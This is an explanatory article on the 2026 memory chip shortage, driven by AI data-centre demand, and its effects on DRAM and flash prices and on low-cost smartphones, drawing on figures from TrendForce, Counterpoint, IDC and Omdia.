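# How the 2026 memory shortage affected phones, laptops, graphics chips, consoles and cars

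## Why memory for consumer devices became scarce

The memory shortage of 2026 is a worldwide shortfall in the chips that phones, computers, cars and other electronic devices use to hold data. It began to push up prices in the second half of 2025 and continued throughout 2026. The main cause is the construction of data centres for artificial intelligence. Their owners buy many of the same kinds of memory as consumer device makers, can pay more, and order years ahead.

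Most of the market figures come from two research firms, TrendForce and Counterpoint Research. TrendForce put worldwide sales of DRAM, the working memory of a device, at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*) and $192.6 billion a year later (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). The quantity of memory shipped grew far less, so most of the increase came from higher prices.

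### The kinds of memory

Nearly every device contains two kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM, commonly called RAM, holds whatever the device is working on. Each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to renew it constantly, and the contents vanish when the power goes off. NAND flash stores files and apps in cells that trap charge and keep it for years without power. Manufacturers make both on silicon wafers, discs about 30 centimetres across that they cut into individual chips, but the production lines differ and a DRAM factory cannot readily switch to flash.

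DRAM comes in several forms. DDR4 and its successor DDR5 are the ordinary types in PCs and servers. LPDDR uses less power and goes into phones and thin laptops; LPDDR5X is newer than LPDDR4X. GDDR is a fast type placed around a graphics chip, and current cards use GDDR7. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of DRAM chips beside an AI processor, with a very wide connection between the two. Manufacturers measure the capacity of single chips in gigabits (Gb), while device makers measure the memory in their products in gigabytes (GB), each equal to eight gigabits.

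All these forms of DRAM use the same basic cell and much of the same equipment, so a manufacturer can shift production from one to another. Phone makers therefore compete for factory capacity with companies that buy DRAM for other products.

### How HBM reduces the supply of other memory

An HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip of the same capacity because it needs room for vertical wires through the silicon and for its wide connection to the processor, so fewer fit on a wafer. Stacking adds further losses, because one bad chip or faulty joint can ruin the whole stack. Micron, the American memory maker, told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest version, takes about three times the wafer supply of DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same generation of process. It expected a higher ratio for the next version, HBM4.

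Suppose a factory gets 100 units of ordinary DDR5 memory from 100 wafers. If its owner moves 15 of those wafers to HBM, DDR5 output falls to 85 units, and the HBM wafers yield about 5 units for AI buyers. Total output falls by about a tenth, even though the factory processes as many wafers as before. *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026), by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, makes this effect central to its explanation of the price rise.

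HBM seems to explain less of the shortage in late 2026 than it did at the start, though. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026), show that HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year. DDR revenue rose by 500% and LPDDR revenue by almost 400%, so HBM's share of the total fell. Because prices changed so much, revenue is a poor guide to how many wafers went to each type of memory, but the figures do show that buyers were also bidding hard for ordinary memory.

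Counterpoint attributes much of that bidding to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Agents rely less exclusively on the AI accelerators that use HBM and more on a server's general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use ordinary DRAM. By Counterpoint's count, AI data centres used to install four accelerators for every CPU, now install two, and may approach one. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin server racks, each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, as much as 96 laptops with 16GB each and nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

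Some of this server memory is LPDDR5X, the type also used in higher-end phones. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* lists it with HBM and server modules among the products for which AI had raised demand. Phone makers therefore lost supply to data centres both because manufacturers made HBM on wafers that could have been used for phone memory and because servers used LPDDR5X that could have gone into phones.

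### Who makes memory, and for whom

Samsung (37.8%), SK Hynix (28.7%) and Micron (20.6%) together earned about 87% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. Each company decides months ahead how many wafers to start for each product, and a wafer then spends months in the factory. A phone maker that runs short in June therefore cannot get more memory by July at any price unless another buyer gives up some of its supply.

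All three suppliers put servers first. TrendForce's analysis found that suppliers gave server products priority over PCs and phones, and that high costs led buyers to switch to lower-capacity modules. In its *Server DRAM Industry Analysis*, the firm added that the Korean and American suppliers were concentrating capacity on their main cloud customers, and that prioritizing HBM had helped reduce stocks of standard DRAM to historic lows. Micron even closed its consumer brand, Crucial.

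SK Hynix's large commitment to HBM lowered its share of the DRAM market once ordinary memory became more lucrative. Lapedus's *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* put its share of HBM sales at 57% in the third quarter of 2025. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, citing Counterpoint's data, reported that its share of the whole DRAM market fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% a year later, even as its revenue more than tripled. SK Hynix depended more on HBM than the other two large DRAM makers, and HBM prices had not risen with those of ordinary DRAM.

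Jeongku Choi, an analyst at Counterpoint, said in GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* that margins on general-purpose DRAM passed those on HBM for the first time in the last quarter of 2025. This gave suppliers a short-term reason to move wafers back towards memory for PCs and phones, but contracts limited how far they could do so. Micron, for example, had already settled price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DRAM prices surged 90-95%, memory suppliers booked two years out* (2026). PC and phone makers also had to compete with server buyers for general-purpose DRAM.

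The shortage was worst for older types of memory, because suppliers were retiring them anyway. SemiMedia, a trade news site, reported that supply was shrinking rapidly for LPDDR4 and for eMMC, a simple form of flash storage common in cheap devices.

Smaller manufacturers have picked up some of this business. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC make DRAM on older production processes, and TrendForce describes them as filling gaps that the big three left. Their DRAM revenue grew by between 49% and 74% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, partly because prices rose. Together they took in about $5.9 billion, or 3% of the market. They can help makers of televisions or routers, but they are too small to change the supply of phone memory.

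The Chinese company CXMT is the more serious newcomer. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 5% a year later, according to Counterpoint figures cited by Lapedus. It reached 10% in the second quarter of 2026, then slipped to 9% in the third. The market's total revenue grew almost fivefold in the year to that quarter, so CXMT's revenue rose about eightfold. Counterpoint expects further pressure on CXMT's share as its competitors ship more HBM4, which sells at a higher price. CXMT could therefore lose revenue share while shipping more chips.

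It is harder to judge how much CXMT has eased the shortage for device makers outside China. TrendForce attributes Chinese suppliers' fast growth in server memory to domestic demand and policies that favour local products, which suggests that much of the new supply stays in China. Access to equipment also limits Chinese suppliers' expansion. In 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly stopped selling used chip-making machines to Chinese buyers because they feared a US reaction.

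### Contract prices, spot prices and long-term agreements

Most memory is sold at contract prices, which large buyers negotiate directly with suppliers, usually for a quarter and sometimes for a month. Smaller buyers and traders use the spot market, where they pay the day's price for immediate delivery. Spot prices react faster but reflect a much smaller volume of trade, and they can stall when buyers refuse to pay more. Read's *Memory Spot Price Update*, one of TrendForce's regular updates, reported that the spot price of mainstream DDR4 rose by only 0.28% because buyers would not accept sellers' higher quotes. A flat spot price during a shortage may therefore mean that the remaining buyers cannot afford to pay more.

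Long-term agreements reserve supply over several quarters or years, and in this cycle many also cap the price. TrendForce estimates that price caps covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases by volume in late 2026. These agreements have made large buyers less reliant on the spot market, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that this could soften the industry's usual swings.

Buyers without an agreement that caps prices may face larger increases. If prices did not rise at all in the half of the market under a ceiling, a 10% rise in the average price would require a rise of about 20% in the other half, assuming both halves started at the same price. Real ceilings leave some room for increases, so 20% is an upper bound. Two phone makers can therefore face quite different memory costs in the same quarter.

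After signing their agreements, the large North American cloud companies still ordered additional server modules in the quarterly market. TrendForce names those extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026.

### How the shortage built up

The shortage followed a glut. Sales of PCs and phones fell after the pandemic, memory prices collapsed, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cut production in 2022 and 2023 to stop prices falling. Industry-wide revenue from DRAM and flash was only about $85–90 billion at the low point in 2023, according to *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026). The cuts used up the surplus stock, as intended. But they came when decisions about new factories would determine how much memory the world could make in 2026, and companies rarely choose to add capacity while they are losing money on every chip.

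Demand for HBM grew quickly from 2024 as AI companies bought accelerators. Suppliers sold out of HBM, and by late 2025 they seemed to have sold out for 2026 too. They converted production lines to make more of it. By September 2025 Samsung was reportedly targeting 60,000 wafers a month on its newest DRAM process for HBM4 alone.

In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory for Stargate, its data-centre programme. A letter of intent records a plan to do business and normally obliges nobody to deliver or to pay. Reports at the time put Stargate's possible requirement at up to 900,000 wafers a month, or as much as 40% of world DRAM output. The 40% compares Stargate's possible future need with the industry's capacity at the time, about 2.25 million wafers a month if both reported numbers are right. Many later accounts wrongly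 presented it as the share of the world's DRAM that OpenAI already consumes.

Later events do not support the larger claim. In autumn 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that it was "quite terrible" that so much scarce DRAM sits in personal computers. He later said the remark had been taken out of context. Two days after the episode came out, he met about 50 Samsung executives. Neither company had reported a supply deal by 11 November, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. OpenAI uses a great deal of memory, but much of it is in computers that cloud companies own, so outsiders cannot easily separate its share from theirs.

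The letters may still have mattered as a signal, since they gave every other large buyer a reason to secure supply early, but it is hard to say how much. The upturn had begun before OpenAI's announcement. DRAM revenue rose 30.9% in the quarter before it, because of both higher prices and larger shipments.

The cloud companies' own orders seem to have been the stronger cause. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others had placed open-ended orders for as much memory as suppliers could deliver, at any price. Customers usually limit a price rise by buying less, but open-ended orders remove that limit. TrendForce (2025) had already reported in November that because cloud companies were flexible about cost, buyers in every other market had to raise their offers to get any supply. Around the same time, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called the gap between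 demand and supply "the highest that we have ever seen".

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the major cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026, and that memory would account for 47% of it. At that rate, their spending on memory in 2026 would equal about 93% of their total capital spending in 2025 (1.98 × 0.47), which included buildings, processors and networks. Part of the increase reflects higher memory prices, which these companies helped to cause.

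Fear of the shortage also made it worse. Counterpoint Research raised its forecast for the third-quarter increase in DRAM prices from 5–10% to 10–20% because customers kept bringing orders forward (*Tight Supply, Rising Prices*, 2026). TrendForce also saw server buyers stockpiling in case they could not finish machines later. Other companies were therefore probably storing some of the memory that device makers could not get in 2026.

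### Why factories could not catch up

A new memory factory costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, engineers then need more time to raise the yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, and then to bring the lines up to full volume. Existing factories can add little output in the meantime because they already run at roughly 95% of capacity in a boom, by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

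Memory makers have the money to expand this time, but new factories take time to bring into production. TechInsights expected Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, after paying for their investments. Counterpoint expects most of the important new factories to start production only in 2028, according to *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng). Samsung's finance chief has said that supply will probably stay tight through that year.

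Supply did grow before then. Manufacturers can fit more equipment into existing buildings and move to finer production processes that put more bits on each wafer. SemiMedia reported that Counterpoint expected DRAM output to rise by about 24% in 2026. That would be a large increase in most years, but it fell well short of data centre demand, and device makers competed for the remaining supply.

### Prices from mid-2025 to late 2026

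In November 2025, TrendForce forecast that contract prices of conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) would rise by 45–50% in the final quarter of the year. Three months later it expected a further 90–95% rise in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq (2026). DRAM revenue rose 80% that quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported in TelecomLive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*. Growth was still close to 60% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), before slowing in the third.

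| Quarter | DRAM revenue (change on previous quarter) | Evidence on prices | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4bn (+30.9%) | Seasonal rise at SK Hynix | Asia Business Daily, TrendForce |
| Q4 2025 | about $53.6bn (+29.4%) | Average price up about 40% at Samsung, mid-20s per cent at SK Hynix | Evertiq |
| Q1 2026 | about $97bn (+80%) | Forecast for conventional DRAM: +90–95% | TelecomLive, Evertiq |
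| Q2 2026 | $154.7bn (+59.5%) | Sharp rise in contract prices | Evertiq |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6bn (+24.5%) | Average price per bit up about 20% (calculation below) | Evertiq |
| Q4 2026 | Quarter not over | Forecast for conventional DRAM: +10–15% | Evertiq |

Memory prices rose faster than analysts had predicted. In December 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* forecast an increase of 20% or more in the first quarter of 2026. By April, TechInsights was reporting that prices had passed the most extreme case in its models. Bajarin's February projection of $550–570 billion in revenue for the whole memory industry in 2026 also looks too low, because DRAM alone brought in about $444 billion in the first three quarters. Device makers who set their 2026 budgets in the autumn of 2025 were planning with forecasts like these.

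The most widely quoted figures on DRAM revenue and shipments come from Counterpoint's report on the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose 369% from the same quarter of 2025, while shipments rose about 4% from the previous quarter. *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (钛媒体 [TMTPost], 2026) makes the two periods explicit. Because they differ, dividing 4.69 by 1.04 to get a 4.5-fold increase doesn't show how much the average price per bit rose over the year.

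When revenue and shipment figures cover the same periods, dividing the revenue ratio by the shipment ratio gives the change in average price. Third-quarter revenue was 1.245 times second-quarter revenue, and shipments, measured in bits, were 1.04 times as large, so the average price rose by about 20% (1.245 / 1.04 ≈ 1.20). The revenue figure is TrendForce's and the shipment figure is Counterpoint's, but the two firms' totals for the market are close. The full-year change is only an estimate. If shipments grew by about the 24% that Counterpoint expected for 2026, dividing the revenue ratio of 4.69 by 1.24 gives an average price about 3.8 times its level a year before.

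The price rise is easier to calculate for flash storage (NAND) than for working memory, because year-on-year shipment growth is available. NAND revenue in the third quarter rose around 400% from a year earlier, to about five times its previous level, while the number of bits shipped rose 14%, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). Dividing 5 by 1.14 gives an average price per bit about 4.4 times that of a year earlier. Device makers were paying several times the old price for both storage and working memory, so they could not offset the rise in one with savings on the other.

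Averages like these mix server and consumer products, so the prices of single chips are a useful check. According to TechRadar, a 16Gb DDR5 chip cost $8.70 on contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, 5.5 times as much. A laptop with 16GB of memory needs eight of these chips, so their total price rose from about $70 to $384.

The other is the 8Gb DDR4 chip for PCs, a long-standing benchmark, which reached a record $27.50 in October 2026, up 5.8% from September. The chip holds one gigabyte, so this is about $3.44 per gigabit. The average across all DRAM in the third quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, and the newer DDR5 chip worked out at $3.00. TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A type of PC memory that dates from the mid-2010s therefore now costs about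 as much per gigabit as the most advanced memory for AI processors.

By the end of the year, there were signs that memory prices were rising more slowly. The price of a benchmark flash chip, the 128Gb MLC, stayed at $30.61 in October after 21 months of increases. But MLC is an older, specialised kind of flash, and TrendForce still expected NAND contract prices in general to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce says DRAM prices are rising more slowly because long-term agreements cap them and because PC and phone makers, especially those that sell the cheapest phones, are getting close to the most they can pay.

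## Low-cost smartphones: when memory became the largest cost

Phone makers that sell handsets for under $200 have the least room to pay more for memory. The industry shipped 533 million of these phones in 2025, more than two in every five smartphones, according to figures from the research firm IDC in GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, memory made up about a fifth of such a phone's build cost, which is what the maker pays for its parts. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that by July 2026, DRAM alone, without the added cost of flash storage, had overtaken the processor as the most expensive single part of a smartphone.

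### Where the 40% estimate came from

Memory typically accounts for about 20% of the cost of making an entry-level phone, but that share was expected to reach nearly 40% by the middle of 2026, according to iClarified's *Global Memory Shortage to Hit Smartphones and Macs Until 2027* (2026), which summarises an April 2026 article in Nikkei Asia.

The source of this estimate is unclear. iClarified credits Counterpoint with the article's figures on factory capacity and IDC with its forecast for phone sales, but credits nobody with the 20% and 40% figures. Counterpoint seems the most likely source because its own series also starts at 20%, in the third quarter of 2025, according to 황 (2026) in the Korean news article *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑*. This evidence is only circumstantial, since a supplier or phone maker could have given Nikkei a similar number.

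Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) put memory at 43% of a low-end phone's build cost for the first quarter, so the 40% forecast was too low. The report came out five weeks before the forecast. If the forecast also came from Counterpoint, it was already out of date.

### Why other estimates are higher

Counterpoint's 43% is for a specific phone with a wholesale price under $200, 6GB of LPDDR4X memory and 128GB of eMMC storage. Omdia, another research firm, published much higher figures later in the spring. Its *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%* puts memory at nearly 60% of the build cost of phones under $400 and more than 64% for phones under $99.

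Both studies describe the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint published its estimate three weeks before the quarter ended, so memory price rises late in the quarter may account for a little of the gap.

The price bands don't explain the difference either. Counterpoint sorts phones by wholesale price (what a distributor or shop pays), while Omdia seems to use retail prices, since 9to5Google describes its lowest band as phones that sell for $99 or less. A phone near the top of Counterpoint's band could therefore cost well over $200 in a shop. But Omdia's wider band goes up to $400, and memory is normally a smaller part of the cost of a more expensive phone. In Counterpoint's figures for phones with a wholesale price of $400–600, DRAM and flash together came to 25% in the same quarter. On price alone, Omdia's share for phones under $400 should be lower than Counterpoint's 43%.

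| Estimate | Phones covered | Period | Memory's share of build cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| iClarified, retelling Nikkei | Entry-level | Mid-2026 (forecast) | Nearly 40% |
| Counterpoint Research | Wholesale under $200, 6GB + 128GB | Q1 2026 | 43% |
| Omdia | Under $400 | Q1 2026 | Nearly 60% |
| Omdia | Under $99 | Q1 2026 | Over 64% |
| Counterpoint, reported by 황 | Low-end | 2026 (published in November) | 54% |

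Differences in RAM and storage probably matter more. Omdia's figure covers all phones under $400, including models with 8GB of RAM and 256GB of storage, while Counterpoint's typical phone has less of both. The firms may also use different memory prices or count the other parts differently.

Omdia and Counterpoint agree much more closely on how fast the cost of memory grew. Omdia found that memory's share of the cost of phones under $400 nearly doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so it must have started at about 30%. If the other parts kept the same price, the memory in a phone came to cost about 3.2 times as much by Omdia's figures (a rise from 31% to 59%) and about 3 times as much by Counterpoint's (20% to 43%). Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a cheap phone's cost was memory before the worst of the shortage.

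Counterpoint bases its estimates on teardowns, in which analysts take a phone apart, identify the components, and price each one from their market data. This is good evidence of which chips a phone contains and how large they are, but much weaker evidence of what the maker paid. A company that stocked up in mid-2025, or that has a long-term agreement with a price cap, may have paid half as much for the same chip as a company that bought it on the spot market in March. A teardown would give both phones the same build cost. The 43% is therefore best read as an estimate for that phone at that quarter's prices, and some makers will have paid more or less.

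Memory's share of a phone's cost can also rise when makers spend less on other parts, even if the price of memory stays the same. Omdia reports that makers were saving on display panels, sensors and radio parts. If memory costs $54 and everything else $71, cutting the cost of the other parts by a tenth raises memory's share from 43% to 46%.

### Working through the build cost

Counterpoint estimated that the cost of building a low-end phone rose by 25% in the first quarter of 2026, assuming the prices of other parts stayed the same, and that memory then made up 43% of that cost.

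If the phone's build cost at the end of 2025 is set at 100, it rose to 125 a quarter later. Memory made up 43% of that, or about 54, and the other parts made up the remaining 71. The price of the other parts did not change, so memory accounted for 29 of the original 100. The cost of the phone's memory therefore rose from 29 to 54, or about 87%.

In the same report, Counterpoint put the quarter's price rises at over 50% for mobile DRAM and over 90% for flash. If the rises were exactly 50% and 90%, flash would have to make up more than nine-tenths of the memory bill for the average to be 87%, which is implausible for a phone with 6GB of RAM. If DRAM and flash each made up half, the memory bill would rise by 70%, the build cost would rise by about 20%, and memory's share would be 41%. This matches the report's summary, which gives the increase in build cost as "over 20%". The numbers are roughly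 consistent, but a 25% increase would require price rises somewhat steeper than the stated minimums. That is possible, because the older types of memory used in cheap phones were especially scarce.

Counterpoint found that smartphone memory prices rose by more than 80% in the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Memory | Other parts | Build cost | Memory's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
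| Q3 2025 | 18 | 71 | 89 | 20% | Share from Counterpoint |
| Q4 2025 | 29 | 71 | 100 | 29% | Worked back from Q1 2026 |
| Q1 2026 | 54 | 71 | 125 | 43% | Counterpoint's estimate |
| Q2 2026 | 97 | 71 | 168 | 58% | Memory price up 80%, same phone |

The last row is calculated for an unchanged phone, but real phones changed. Counterpoint's November figure for low-end phones was 54%, a little below the 58% in the table. Makers may have fitted less memory by then, or Counterpoint may have changed its typical phone. If the other parts stayed at the same price, a rise in memory's share from 20% to 54% means that memory cost 4.7 times as much as a year before. This is slightly more than the market-wide increases in price per bit over roughly the same period, which were about 3.8 times for DRAM and 4.4 times for flash.

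Counterpoint itself had expected a much smaller increase. In December 2025 it estimated that higher memory prices had already raised the build cost of low-end phones by about 25%, and it forecast a further 10–15% rise through the first half of 2026, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Shipments to Drop in 2026 as Memory Shortage Pushes Prices Higher*. Based on the figures above, the cost rose 68% over those six months.

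Retail price forecasts went out of date in the same way. In March, Counterpoint expected the retail price of low-end phones to rise by about $30. But if a phone's parts cost $80 at the end of 2025, its build cost would rise by $20 in the first quarter of 2026 and by another $34 in the second. A $30 price rise would cover just over half of that $54 increase, before retail margin and sales tax. Tom's Hardware's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (2026) uses the example of a phone whose price jumps from $150 to $220. By mid-2026, a rise of about that size was needed to cover the higher build cost, margin and tax.

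### Why makers couldn't just use less memory

The obvious response is to put less memory in the phone. This helps, but not much.

Part of the reason is that a memory chip with half the capacity costs more than half as much. Suppliers have to make, test and package every chip, however small, and Tom's Hardware describes a "cost floor" that has also risen.

Even without a cost floor, cutting a phone's memory from 6GB to 4GB would bring only modest savings. Suppose that DRAM accounts for 27 of the 125 build cost of Counterpoint's phone, which is half of its memory bill, and that the price of DRAM is proportional to capacity. The cut would then save 9, a little over a third of the 25 that memory had added to the build cost in that quarter alone, and the maker would have a worse phone to sell.

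Software limits how far manufacturers can cut memory. The operating system takes up a fixed amount of RAM before the user opens anything, and a phone that runs short has to keep closing and reloading apps. The system and its updates also take up a large part of a small flash chip. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* says that most phones and PCs already come with the minimum that users expect, so manufacturers can't cut much when prices rise. Few owners would notice if a flagship went from 16GB to 12GB, but a 4GB phone has no room for a similar cut.

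Cheap phones also depend on LPDDR4X, one of the older memory types that suppliers were retiring. Many budget processors don't support the newer LPDDR5X, so switching to it often means changing the processor, which requires redesigning the circuit board and usually paying more for the chip. The phone maker would also have to compete for LPDDR5X with server makers.

### What the makers did

They used several measures at once, but none was enough to keep the cheapest phones on sale in close to their previous numbers.

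Many phone makers went back to older processors. Jatwala's Counterpoint report, *Smartphone OEMs Migrating to Older Budget SoCs*, describes budget and mid-tier brands doing this to hold down build costs. Using an older processor saves money on what used to be the most expensive chip, but it can also tie the phone to older LPDDR4X memory for longer.

Budget phones got weaker specifications even as their prices rose. *메모리값 폭등에 中 저가폰 '직격탄'* (김, 2026) describes this as a "configuration downgrade" in China. Wccftech reported that TrendForce expected entry-level phones to return to 4GB of RAM. Buyers who compare only the shop prices of old and new models will therefore underestimate the increase. If a $170 phone with 4GB of RAM replaces a $150 phone with 6GB, the buyer pays 13% more and gets a third less RAM.

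Omdia reports that Transsion, OPPO, vivo, Honor and Xiaomi, among others, raised retail prices significantly just to keep a thin margin. But people who buy the cheapest phones are the most likely to decide against buying when prices rise. Omdia concluded that low-end models were already becoming unprofitable and that makers were gradually leaving this part of the market.

Suppliers cited in *Memory costs slash low-end phone output and pressure PA shipments* (Liu, 2026) also said brands were cutting production and delaying new models as their margins shrank. Orders for power amplifiers, the chips that boost a phone's radio signal, fell as a result. *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026) also reports that brands were reducing their low-end and mid-range models, though handset makers said demand might hold up better than expected.

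Processor shipments provide a cross-check because every phone needs exactly one main processor. Wang (2026) reported in *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* that Counterpoint expected shipments of entry-level phone processors to fall by more than 30% in 2026, compared with 14% for all phone processors. Some of that drop could come from phone makers using up processors they already had, but a difference this large is hard to explain without a large cut in the number of cheap phones.

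### Memory from old phones

The most unusual response was to reuse old chips. *How bad is the memory crunch?* (Moon, 2026) reported in November that a new budget phone sold in 2027 could contain a memory chip from a phone used for years. Workshops remove the chip from the old circuit board, clean it, and attach new solder balls so that a factory can mount it again, a process called reballing.

TrendForce estimates that phones with reballed memory make up 3–4% of the smartphone market in 2026 and will reach 7–9% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Reballed Memory May Reach 9% of Smartphone Market in 2027* (2026). Most of the available reballed chips are 4GB LPDDR4X, which go into cheaper 4G phones. Reballed chips make up a smaller share of phone memory by capacity, since 4GB is much less than the average phone contains.

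Phones with second-hand memory could make up a much larger share of the low end than of the whole market. IDC expects the industry to ship 953 million smartphones in 2027, so 7–9% would be between 67 and 86 million phones. If all of them cost less than $200, they would make up between 37% and 48% of the phones that IDC expects in that price range. This is an upper limit because some of them may cost more, and it combines two firms' forecasts. Still, it suggests that second-hand memory could become a normal component of very cheap phones. Counterpoint also found that some smaller makers were considering recycled or lower-grade memory, according to 황.

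It is harder to predict how long these chips will last. DRAM does not wear out quickly in normal use, but removing and remounting a chip exposes it to heat two more times. Flash wears out because each cell survives only a limited number of writes, so a reused storage chip is riskier than reused RAM.

### Phones under $100 and under $200

Shipments of the cheapest phones fell first. IDC counted 173 million phones under $100 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments in that segment were almost 60% lower than a year earlier, and IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) predicted a faster fall in the second half of the year.

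This decline extended beyond poor countries. US sales of phones under $100 fell by 64% in the same quarter, while the overall US market fell by 5%, according to Counterpoint data in TechSpot's *The memory crisis is killing off sub-$100 smartphones* (2026).

Omdia warned that memory for these phones could cost as much as 400% more by the third quarter, and considered it "virtually impossible" to make them at a profit, the Korean news site mt.co.kr (2026) reported. After a 400% rise, memory that used to cost $15 per phone would cost $75, leaving $25 of a $100 retail price for every other part, assembly, transport and the shop.

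IDC's analysts doubt that this segment will recover. Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called it "permanently uneconomical" as early as February. They expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 but not to return to their old level. A phone that retailed at $95 was only just viable at 2025 memory prices, so a partial fall in those prices would not make it viable again.

IDC's December forecast for phones under $200 is about 180 million in 2027, down two-thirds from 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, so the December revision cut it by more than a third.

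Some of these phones will stay on sale but leave the category, though, as when a $180 model rises to $210. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) gives IDC's totals for all smartphones. Shipments of 1.09 billion in 2026, after a 14% fall, imply about 1.27 billion in 2025. Subtracting the phones under $200 leaves roughly 735 million phones above that price in 2025 and 773 million in 2027. IDC therefore expects shipments of phones above $200 to rise slightly during a severe slump, most likely because price increases push some cheaper models above $200. Even if the whole increase of nearly 40 million came from such models, it would offset only about a ninth of the 353 million phones lost from the lower category. More phones could have moved up if sales of those already above $200 fell at the same time.

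Counterpoint forecasts further ahead than IDC and is less pessimistic. It expects annual shipments of phones under $200 to be more than 230 million lower in 2030 than in 2025 (Cawley, 2026, *Cheap smartphones could soon be a thing of the past*). That is a fall of about 40% (권, 2026, *메모리값 상승에 저가폰 '직격탄'…2030년 출하량 40%↓*), which would leave roughly 350 million a year, almost twice IDC's figure for 2027. Both forecasts can be right if low-end shipments partly recover after 2027.

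Whether it does will depend on the price of older memory, and research firms' forecasts differ. TrendForce said in December that LPDDR4X and flash prices could start to fall earlier in 2027 than it had expected, partly because phone makers had cut production, according to GeekRadar. A month earlier, Counterpoint had forecast that mobile DRAM prices would stay flat in the fourth quarter of 2026 and then rise sharply in the first quarter of 2027. Counterpoint's forecast covers all mobile DRAM, much of which is LPDDR5X, so LPDDR4X could still become cheaper while the average price rises. Even if it did, a manufacturer would still have to order the parts, commit to a production run and persuade shops to stock the phone, as GeekRadar points out.

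### Transsion

The company most exposed to the memory shortage is Transsion, the Chinese maker of the Tecno, Infinix and itel brands and the largest seller of smartphones in Africa. Its shipments fell by 15.8% in the first quarter of 2026, almost three times the market-wide fall of 5.5%, according to TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026). Shipments of Realme, another brand with many cheap models, fell by 13.5%.

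TechInsights blames Transsion's heavy dependence on phones under $200 and its purchases of DRAM on the open market. Those purchases set Transsion apart from competitors that also sell cheap phones. Larger Chinese brands coped better, partly because their average prices were higher and partly because suppliers gave them preferential treatment. Transsion had to pay closer to the spot price for DRAM, which made up most of its costs, and its customers had very little money to spare.

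Much of the damage came after the first quarter. In the second quarter, phone memory prices rose by another 80% and shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60%. Transsion's later results are therefore likely to be worse, unless it has moved to more expensive phones faster than one would expect given its customers' incomes.

### Buyers in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia

In February, Popal and Jeronimo forecast that smartphone shipments to the Middle East and Africa would fall by 20.6% in 2026, the steepest drop of any region. In December, IDC forecast a further 20.1% fall there in 2027, compared with 4.5% in Western Europe. If both forecasts are right, the region will receive 37% fewer smartphones in 2027 than in 2025. This figure is rough because IDC has changed its global forecast for 2026 several times since February.

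The evidence for South Asia is thinner. In February IDC forecast a fall of 13.1% for Asia Pacific excluding Japan and China, a region that includes India, by far South Asia's largest market. This average also covers rich countries such as Australia and South Korea, where cheap phones matter less, so it probably understates the fall in poorer countries. In August IDC expected emerging markets as a group to fall by more than 20% in 2026.

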